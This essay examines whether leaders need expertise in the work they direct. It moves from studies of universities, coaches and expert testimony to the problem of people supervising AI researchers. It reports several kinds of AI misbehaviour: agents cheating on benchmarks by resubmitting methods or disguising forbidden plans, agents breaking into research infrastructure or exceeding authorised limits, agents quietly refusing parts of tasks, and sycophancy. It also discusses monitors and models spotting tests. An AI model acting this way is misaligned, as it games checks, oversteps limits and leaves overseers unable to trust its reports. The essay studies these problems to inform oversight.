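Cheerful people may like both their jobs and their bosses, which would create a link even if bosses made no difference. Comparing each worker with themselves over time removes lasting differences in temperament. The American figures in the table also allow for how friendly workers found their colleagues, as a rough check on passing moods. But a worker who has just had a pay rise may well think better of both the job and the boss. The researchers roughly estimate that making up for a boss one standard deviation less competent would take a change in pay of about 150 per cent. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that ratings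 of the boss also reflect much else about the job.

Artz and colleagues say the last row of the table covers workers for whom only the supervision changed, but none of the variables they list records whether a worker got a new boss. A worker's rating of the boss could change because a new boss arrived, because the old one improved, or because the worker and boss had quarrelled. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that a "newly competent supervisor greatly improves the worker's well-being". In the published version, they more cautiously report that well-being is associated with a rise in the boss's competence. They also found some sign that acquiring a bad boss mattered more than acquiring a good one.

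Competent bosses may help by giving people suitable work. American workers also reported whether they had the chance to do what they did best. For the same worker over time, the answer rose by 0.18 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, with each step up in the boss's rated competence. This supports the idea that expert bosses create better conditions, although it relies on the same competence ratings.

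Artz and colleagues also offer a model of why knowledge of the work might matter. A worker chooses an action *a*, such as how much effort to make, and the boss chooses actions too. In simplified form, the worker's choice satisfies one of these conditions:

worker decides alone: u′(a) = c′(a)

worker and boss agree: u′(a) + λv′(a) = c′(a)

Here u′(a) is what the worker gains from a little more of the action, v′(a) is what the boss gains, c′(a) is the cost to the worker, and λ sets how much the boss's gain counts. Suppose an hour spent writing up a failed experiment costs a researcher 5, and is worth 4 to the researcher and 3 to the boss. Without a bargain, the researcher will skip it. If the boss offers something worth 2, each ends up 1 better off. In the model, an expert boss understands the work and the worker well enough to find such bargains, while an inexpert boss sees what the worker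 does without understanding why. Artz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data. The model also assumes that a boss who does not know the work cannot learn enough by asking.

### Distinguished heads of department

Bäker and Goodall asked 487 academics at leading British universities and 128 in Sweden to rate their head of department as a researcher. A fifth called the head "highly distinguished" and another 42 per cent said "distinguished". The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between people who rated their head highly distinguished and people who rated theirs average or worse.

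| Outcome | Using the academic's own rating | Also allowing for life satisfaction | Using other people's ratings (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.85 (0.34) |
| Satisfaction with conditions, such as research time | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.42 (0.52) |
| Not having thought about leaving | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.86 (0.27) |

The differences in the first two columns are large. Academics with a merely "distinguished" head fell in between, at 0.48 for job satisfaction, so a head's scholarship seemed to matter beyond an acceptable minimum. Bäker and Goodall also report that the head's research strength accounts for up to 66 per cent of the variation they could explain, but they could explain little of the variation, so it accounts for only about 7 per cent of the total in job satisfaction.

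The last column leaves out each academic's own rating of the head, which should prevent happy academics from inflating the result by praising everything. But the survey was anonymous, so Bäker and Goodall did not know who shared a head and instead grouped people by country, broad field, and the head's sex and time in the post. One group contained 124 people. Two physicists at Manchester and Oxford could fall into the same group, so many of the "other people" were probably rating a different head. Even on this measure, the result for working conditions, which bears most directly on the umbrella, was not statistically significant.

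Better departments may have both more eminent heads and happier staff. Bäker and Goodall's results held when they controlled for how much each academic had published, but they had no measure of the department's money or reputation. They also surveyed people only once, so they could not see what happened when a head changed, and people who think about leaving may not resign.

In Britain, job satisfaction was 0.82 standard deviations higher among staff with a highly distinguished head, while in Sweden the difference was almost zero. Swedish universities had adopted performance measures to a lesser degree, so heads there may have had less to shelter their staff from. But the link between having such a head and thinking about leaving was about as strong in Sweden as in Britain, and 128 people are too few to draw firm conclusions from either result.

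In a Times Higher Education article, Bäker and Goodall called their results "conclusive" and gave a reason for them, but in the paper they acknowledge that they could not test the mechanism.

### Coaches and team leaders who used to compete

Sport gives a cleaner measure of performance than a satisfaction survey does. In *Why do leaders matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) chose to study professional basketball because it is a narrow field with accurate data. In an earlier version covering 15,000 games, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2008) found that a coach's success as a player about 20 years earlier strongly predicted his team's success. According to Goodall's summary, teams won more games under coaches who had been stars or had played for many years, after controls for other influences on performance.

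A basketball team's goal is clearly to win, whereas research grades and staff satisfaction only partly capture what a university is for. The team's current success also cannot have produced the coach's playing record, which dates from long before the games in question. Good teams may still find it easier to hire former stars. Goodall and colleagues detected the effect within 12 months of a coach's arrival, which makes this explanation slightly less likely, but a team that hires a famous coach may also sign better players in the same summer.

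An effect that quick is unlikely to come from years of better hiring. A coach works with a small group every day and could plausibly use superior knowledge, or the players' respect, to improve results within one season. A vice chancellor has much less contact with most of the staff, so any effect would probably take longer to appear.

People who reach the top of any profession may also be unusually clever, ambitious or famous, and those qualities, rather than their expertise, might make them good leaders. Basketball helps to test whether cleverness is the explanation. Height and speed make a star player but are little use to a coach, so a great playing career is a poorer sign of general intelligence than a great career in economics. The result for long playing careers helps to test fame, since a player can last for years without becoming a star, though he probably needs determination to do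 it. Ambition is harder to rule out. In the American economics departments, the number of papers a head had published did not predict improvement, which suggests that drive was not the explanation there. Each of these tests addresses only one of the three explanations.

The Formula 1 study by Goodall and Pogrebna has a different advantage, because its team leaders include former mechanics as well as former drivers. A former mechanic may have spent as long in the sport as a former driver, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of having done the core work from the effect of years in the sport. Bäker and Goodall list the study among those that link leaders' expertise in the core work to performance. But the link may partly reflect money or fame, since the richest teams can both build faster cars and attract the leaders they want, and former drivers are often famous.

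Research is quite different from both sports. A former player coaches a similar game 20 years later, while a biologist who left the laboratory 20 years ago has not worked with many of the current methods. A coach learns the score the same evening, but a research director may wait years to find out whether a project was worth doing, and has to judge it in the meantime. A former player has also played the same game as everyone on the team, whereas most of a vice chancellor's staff work in fields other than his or her own.

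### Which explanations have the most evidence?

Based on the interviews alone, credibility would be the most important mechanism, but the other evidence suggests a different order. The interviews record what leaders believe about their own success, and most of the 26 interviewees were academics, who had some reason to think well of scholars.

A leader's knowledge of the work is the best-supported explanation because it is the one most closely tied to performance. Basketball teams won more under former star players. A 1967 study of scientific teams by Andrews and Farris, cited by Bäker and Goodall, found that a supervisor's technical ability was the best predictor of a researcher's creative performance. Credibility could produce the same pattern, but it ranks lower because of the evidence from the Chilean hospitals.

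A second way a leader's expertise could help is by improving working conditions. Surveys in Britain, Sweden and the United States mostly agree, but they measure how people feel about their jobs and bosses, not how much better their work was. A third way is through hiring. British research on university departments found that recruitment, retention and promotion practices mattered most, but none of these studies compared the people recruited by eminent heads with those recruited by ordinary ones. A fourth way is through the leader's credibility.

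The explanations based on standards and signals rest almost entirely on the interviews. I would rank standards slightly higher, because a head enforces them largely through hiring and promotion, which do seem to matter. I would rank signalling last, although it would be the easiest to test. A university could use its records to compare who applied for its jobs before and after it announced its new head.

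## Can someone who could not do the work judge it?

A leader who cannot do the core work can hire people who can, but somebody still has to decide whom to hire, which project to fund and whether to believe a surprising result. A university head who sets standards by rejecting weak candidates must be able to recognise them. A leader who relies on an adviser for these judgements still has to decide whether the adviser's judgement is good.

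How hard it is to judge work you could not do depends on what you can see of it. A hospital chief executive who never studied medicine can count how many patients die, but a research director often has no comparable figure. If a scientist reports that a promising idea has failed, the director needs to know whether the idea was bad or the scientist tested it badly, and the two can look the same to a director who could not have run the test.

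### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. More recently, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople who rely on an expert do so blindly. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts* and set out five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other.

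Suppose a director who knows no chemistry employs two chemists, Anna and Ben. Anna says a new catalyst will work in a full-size factory, and Ben says it will not.

The director can start by listening to their arguments. He cannot assess most of what they say about the reaction itself, but he may notice that Anna answers all of Ben's objections while Ben answers none of hers. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable, though inconclusive, sign that Anna knows more. But Anna may just be the better debater, since a well-coached speaker can sound as quick and fluent as a knowledgeable one.

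He can also ask whether other chemists agree with Anna. How much their agreement should raise his confidence depends on how they reached it. Say the director starts out thinking Anna's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that she would make it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Once she makes it, the odds that she is right are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so he should be 80 per cent confident. The table shows how confident he should be if another chemist, Carla, agrees with her.

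| How Carla reached her view | Chance she agrees with Anna if the claim is true | Chance she agrees if it is false | Odds multiplied by | Director's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran her own experiment | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Checked some of Anna's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Repeats whatever Anna says | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

Suppose Anna gives an opinion and Carla only repeats it. Carla's agreement adds no evidence that Anna is right, and neither would that of a hundred people like Carla. Goldman shows that the same is true of anyone who is as likely to agree with Anna when she is wrong as when she is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't hold in general. The problem is likely to be serious with AI researchers, because a leader who asks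 ten copies of the same model may get the same mistake ten times.

Credentials are another form of agreement, since chemists earn their degrees by satisfying established chemists. They are little help if the whole field is mistaken. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

The director may find it easier to discover what each chemist has to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing the chemists' interests doesn't help him choose if both would gain from being believed. He would find it even harder to detect a bias that everyone in the field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to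 attract funding.

Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, if Anna predicted how ten earlier catalysts would perform and was right about nine, the director can see that she knows something, even though he could not have made the predictions himself. He then has some reason to trust her opinion of other chemists too. But he may be unable to find out her record, and many scientific claims take decades to settle. Her earlier successes may also have been on easier problems.

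*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that novices who try to assess the reliability of rival experts will not reliably reach a better-justified judgement.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Some AI developers hope to have AI systems do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Their plan works only if people can tell whether the research is good.

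Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people only need to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than they can, rather than solve the whole problem themselves. He thought people could supervise such a system because evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he believed holds in many fields, including alignment research. Checking a sudoku, for example, takes a minute even if solving it took an hour.

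The principle that judging work is easier than doing it has exceptions. Two came up in the discussion at a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Leike claimed that academic research is not an exception.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued the opposite about buyers in general, first in *What Money Cannot Buy* and again in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. He suggests that Jeff Bezos could probably pay for a cure for cancer if he could tell the person who knows how to find one from the thousands who wrongly claim to know.

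Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applied this to AI researchers. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to be in the client's position. They may ask for the wrong thing, misunderstand what they get, or choose a system that only sounds expert. Worse, they may not notice that something went wrong, so they cannot improve by trial and error.

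Wentworth gives an example in which a manager wants to know whether an AI model is lying about the safety of a plan. A technician examines the model and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, because it is only predicting what text would come next. The manager then trusts the model's answer. But a model that only predicts text has not considered whether the plan is safe, so its answer is worthless even though it is not a lie. Wentworth recommends that the manager learn more about the subject, and he thinks even partial understanding usually helps.

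A review posted below the essay defends a version of Leike's principle. If people could recognise only the good ideas they could have invented themselves, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. Scientists do persuade one another of things that most of them could not have discovered. But this mostly happens among people who know the field, unlike Wentworth's client.

Even if checking is easier, it may not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI researcher produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a reviewer judges 95 per cent of both the good and the bad ones correctly. The reviewer will accept nine or ten of the good proposals and about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so about five in six accepted proposals will be bad. If the developer trains the AI to produce more work like the accepted proposals, the AI may get better at fooling the reviewer. A reader made this objection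 in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, arguing that optimising for what looks promising to a human also rewards whatever misleads that human.

### A measurable method and a conceptual argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between Leike's and Wentworth's. In a talk on automating alignment, Carlsmith (2025) argued that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less optimistic about conceptual research, which they have to judge largely by argument.

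First, suppose an AI researcher proposes a training method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. A human can train a model with the method, ask it several hundred questions and count how often it gives in. Leike's principle holds well here, because running the test is much easier than inventing the method. Wentworth's objection still has some force, because someone has to choose the questions. The model might stop agreeing with users' arithmetic mistakes but continue to flatter them about their poetry, and a person who tested only arithmetic would miss this.

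Suppose the AI researcher argues that a model that is honest on questions people can check will also be honest on questions they cannot check. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody knows the right answers to the second set of questions. A human can still read the argument faster than invent it, and can reject it after finding one bad step. But failing to find a bad step does not show that there is none, and it is weaker evidence the less the reader knows.

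Leike's principle is therefore more convincing for rejecting bad work than for accepting good work. Leaders may not need much expertise if they can safely reject anything doubtful, but if they must eventually act on one of the arguments, they need to be confident that it is right.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith hopes that AI researchers can first do work that experiments can check, and that the results will help people automate conceptual research. He also takes some comfort in other sciences having similar evaluation problems, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But mistakes in those sciences may matter less, and solutions may arrive too late. A reader commented that developers can eventually use revenue to measure whether AI has become more capable, but have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. Developers can also usually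 recover from a failed attempt to make a system more capable, while a serious alignment failure might be permanent.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) are more worried. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI researchers could produce convincing but badly misleading assessments of a system's safety without trying to deceive anyone. Humans supervise many alignment research tasks poorly, so they could miss errors. A leader who had ruled out deliberate sabotage would still have to judge the quality of the work.

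### Judges who know less than the experts

A person who cannot assess an expert's claim might judge it better after hearing another expert attack it. Michael and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). People who had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who had not read it. The judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard only one expert, who might be defending the wrong answer.

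Khan and colleagues tested the same idea with AI models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. These results support Leike to some extent, but the models were much weaker than today's. The task was also unusually easy to judge, because the answer was in the story and the debaters could quote passages as proof. Anna and Ben have no text they could quote to settle whether the catalyst will work.

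Research is hard to judge even for people trained in the field. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, each has accepted about 12 that the other rejected. A leader who relies on a single panel of reviewers therefore gets a noisy opinion, even when all the reviewers are experts.

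### Two tests of AI researchers

Two studies from the summer of 2026 judged the work of AI researchers in different ways. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), human experts read the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) relied on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Both studies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments.

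| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper | Train a small model to stop one kind of bad behaviour |
| Judge | The paper's original authors | Automatic tests, some of them graded by AI models |
| Measure | A score from 1 to 6, as for a conference paper | Share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed |
| Standard of comparison | Papers at a leading AI conference | 30 ideas from 28 human researchers |
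| Result | Scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections | Better than the best human idea on all seven problems compared |

Goldman would advise a novice to consider the interests of both teams. The more favourable study has three authors, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Some of the less favourable study's main authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge in the paper.

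### Papers judged by their rivals

Kirgis and colleagues worked with the people who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. The AI researchers could not look up the answers because neither paper was public. They had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model and further credit for experiments.

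The AI researchers did all the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. The people who wrote the papers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the AI researchers' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the AI researchers tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then abandoned them when the tests failed. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. This is when a director most needs to know whether the idea or the test was at fault.

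David Africa, who co-wrote the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the other paper, objected that the AI researcher had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

A non-expert could have found some of the faults. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15. A careful reader from another science might also have made Nguyen's objection, since it concerns reasoning and not the details of the field. But a reader would need to know the earlier research to see that the second paper contributed little new, or to judge whether the data were good enough.

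A non-expert might instead have asked an AI system for a review, as the AI researchers did. Their own reviewer, a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its ratings were still too high, mostly a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, would have misled a leader who consulted nothing else, because it recommended accepting early drafts. The AI researchers gave its opinion too much weight.

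The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts found, although they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones. The AI researchers mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. That gives Leike's principle some support, because the model seems to have been better at finding faults in papers than at writing good ones. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether AI reviewers can judge research, Kirgis and colleagues would have to give them some good papers too.

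Two papers are a very small sample. The experts knew that an AI system had written the work and had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failings, and they plan to test newer models. In every case the judges knew more about the question than the AI researcher did, so the study cannot show how well a leader who knew less than the AI researcher would judge its work.

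### Methods judged by benchmarks

Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. For each one, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. They proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training each time. The score on each benchmark was:

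share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model resisted users' false beliefs 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues then combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes the root. A method that closed 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero. The AI researchers therefore could not do well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

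The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour.

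The comparison favored the AI researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI researchers could see each score and try again. The AI researchers' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of about 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. The humans had only a few attempts per problem, so they had fewer chances of getting a lucky score.

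In a second comparison, which bears more directly on leadership, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the AI researchers choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. This suggests that an experienced human added little by choosing where to start, at least when the AI researchers could measure their progress within the hour. It does not show that human knowledge was useless, because the AI researchers in both groups had read the same literature, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair try.

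### Could a non-expert have used the scores?

Anyone could read the final scores and see which method did best, but experts had chosen what to measure, and that choice mattered. When Chen and colleagues let AI researchers optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A non-expert who picked a single plausible benchmark would have seen the score rise and thought the problem was solved.

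A non-expert could also have given too much weight to agreement among the AI researchers. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods took the same basic approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But the researchers had all read the same literature survey and could see one another's results, so their agreement was far from independent.

Some of the AI researchers also cheated. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to examine all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported was among them. Nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed, and Chen and colleagues warn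 that an AI researcher trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

They came closest to testing a judge weaker than the system it was improving when they had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. The gap in ability was small, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, but it improved a more capable model because it had a way to measure the results.

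Such measures exist only for problems people already know about. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare kinds of bad behaviour may have no benchmark, which would leave AI researchers with nothing to optimise. Someone would first have to notice the behaviour and work out how to test for it, both of which would be hard for a leader without expertise.

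## What do the findings imply for people who direct AI researchers?

None of the studies of universities, hospitals or laboratories looked at an organisation in which nobody in charge could follow the work. Nearly all the university heads were scholars, and the non-doctors who ran Chile's hospitals had doctors below them to treat patients and object to bad decisions. These studies can help a board choose between a great scholar and a lesser one, or between a doctor and a manager who will employ doctors, but they contain no direct evidence about leaders who are outclassed by the people they direct.

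University heads come closest, because they are outsiders to most of the fields they oversee, as a chemist is to history. Goodall counted top-rated departments in every subject, so if the link she found is causal, most of what a distinguished chemist added must have come from departments outside chemistry. That is encouraging for anyone who has to direct work they don't fully understand. What a person learns in one field, such as how long good research takes or when an excuse for a failed project is plausible, may help in others.

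But the chemist could ask historians at other universities to review a colleague's book or sit on an appointment panel, and every few years government panels graded the history department. She only had to find independent historians and decide when to believe them. If AI researchers come to outperform every human, the only outside experts their director can ask will be other AI systems.

### Which advantages of expert leaders remain?

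The explanations for why expertise helps people lead human specialists apply unevenly to AI researchers.

| How expertise may help | With human specialists | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Staff give way to a leader whose research they respect | Mostly disappears, because the systems take instructions from people with no research record |
| Signals and recruitment | Strong candidates apply, and good staff stay | Mostly disappears, because a laboratory can run more copies of a model |
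| Working conditions | The leader protects staff from paperwork | Changes into supplying computing power, tools and clear instructions |
| Setting standards | The leader decides whom to hire and promote | Remains, as the choice of tests and of what counts as finished |
| Choosing directions | The leader backs promising problems | Remains for as long as people choose better than the systems do |
| Judging results | The leader recognises weak work | Remains, and gets harder as the systems improve |

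Credibility still matters with the people in the laboratory. A research director who wants to stop a promising project has to persuade the people who have spent a year on it, and they may listen more readily to a respected scientist. AI researchers may object too little. A sycophantic model may praise and carry out a plan that a human chemist would often call foolish. A leader who hears fewer objections has to find more of the mistakes alone, which takes more knowledge of the work.

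A leader's standards probably matter more when directing AI researchers than when directing people. A head of department with poor judgement might hire two or three weak people a year, but the other staff will keep to standards they learned elsewhere. If the director of a thousand AI researchers chooses a faulty test of success, all thousand may work to pass it.

### How AI researchers differ from human specialists

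Human specialists keep one another in check. A scientist who invents data risks a career that took decades to build, and rivals have good reason to look for the fraud. A supervisor who can't follow the work of able scientists can therefore give them freedom and rely on their training, ambitions and peers to keep them honest. Specialists' aims sometimes differ from their organisation's, like those of the surgeon who favours surgery when money is short. But leaders have long experience of such biases and know roughly what to expect.

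Nobody has comparable experience with AI researchers, and developers cannot yet be sure what aims these systems acquire in training. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In July OpenAI had also found that some of its AI agents, which can take actions such as running code, had broken into its research infrastructure.

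A less dramatic case suggests that supervisors can easily miss a problem. According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic disclosed that some Claude agents had refused to do parts of a task. The human operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. A human researcher who objected to an assignment would probably have told someone, or at least have been visibly unhappy.

AI researchers also produce more work than people can read. By October 2026, each OpenAI researcher was overseeing agents that did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours of work, per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At Anthropic, people in some teams would have needed more than half the working week just to read everything Claude produced in their sessions, according to iXBT's *Anthropic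 сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

Checking then limits how much a laboratory gains from faster work. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of research and 20 hours of checking. If AI researchers do the research ten times faster and people check at the old speed, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, and checking takes up 71 per cent of that time. Even if the research took no time, the project would take 20 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic.

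A laboratory can avoid the limit by letting AI systems do the checking, and Anthropic largely does. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given time in August. Each week, automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work and passed about 50 of the most serious to humans, or one in every 2,000 flagged. This may be a sensible use of people's time, but Anthropic's managers depend on the monitors to select what they see.

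In some ways AI researchers are easier to supervise than professors. Their director can record every command they run, give the same task to twenty copies with slightly different instructions, or switch them off. Every week, a director who knows no chemistry could mix ten solved problems in with a hundred unsolved ones and see how many of the ten the AI researcher gets right, which a university head could not do with a chemistry department. The method would mislead the director if the unsolved problems were harder, or if the AI researcher could tell which problems were tests and took more care over them.

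### Who does what in the laboratories now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

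The agents have since improved at working alone. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often they succeeded without help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people learning what to delegate.

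Choosing directions remains mostly a human job, according to the researchers interviewed. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. People may overrate their own contributions, so these interviews could understate what the agents added. One of the researchers had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last much longer.

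People still have to judge the results too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents struggled with research judgement and experiment planning. Work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A leader without expertise would be more likely to accept such work.

In September, Anthropic published a different measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, an AI system leads a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction while a human supervises. The word is misleading in a discussion of leadership, because a person still decides that the task is worth doing. Over 90 per cent of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of the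 task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Both companies assessed themselves, and Anthropic used its own product to do it. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew up about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated how far each kind of task was automated. If Claude overestimates what Claude can do, the figure will be too high. Staff opinions are a weak check on this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was too small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

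In a later outside study, conducted with Anthropic from August to October 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. METR also found that researchers mainly used the models as assistants, which supports the companies' claim that people remain in charge. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

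The people who direct agents at these companies are therefore mostly specialists, and they seem to have better judgement than the agents. So the laboratories are a poor test of how leaders would do if they were less capable than those they direct. They may become a better test if agents improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that he expects to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within his lifetime.

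### An experiment with human and AI followers

Some skill at leading people seems to carry over to leading AI agents. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model far weaker than the models now doing research.

Each team solved puzzles, such as identifying the species of a rare fish from five possibilities. Every member received eight clues, half of which nobody else could see. The followers could talk only to the leader, who had to get their clues and then give each answer a probability. If the clues rule out three of the five species but don't distinguish between the other two, the best answer is 50 per cent for each. A leader who never asks the one follower who knows that the fish has no yellow scales will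 wrongly give the Yellowfish some probability.

The people who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation between their scores with humans and with AI agents was 0.81 after a correction for measurement error, and 0.67 without it. Some of that link reflects skills that would help with any team, such as solving puzzles quickly, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues adjusted for these skills. A leader one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, whether the followers were humans or AI agents.

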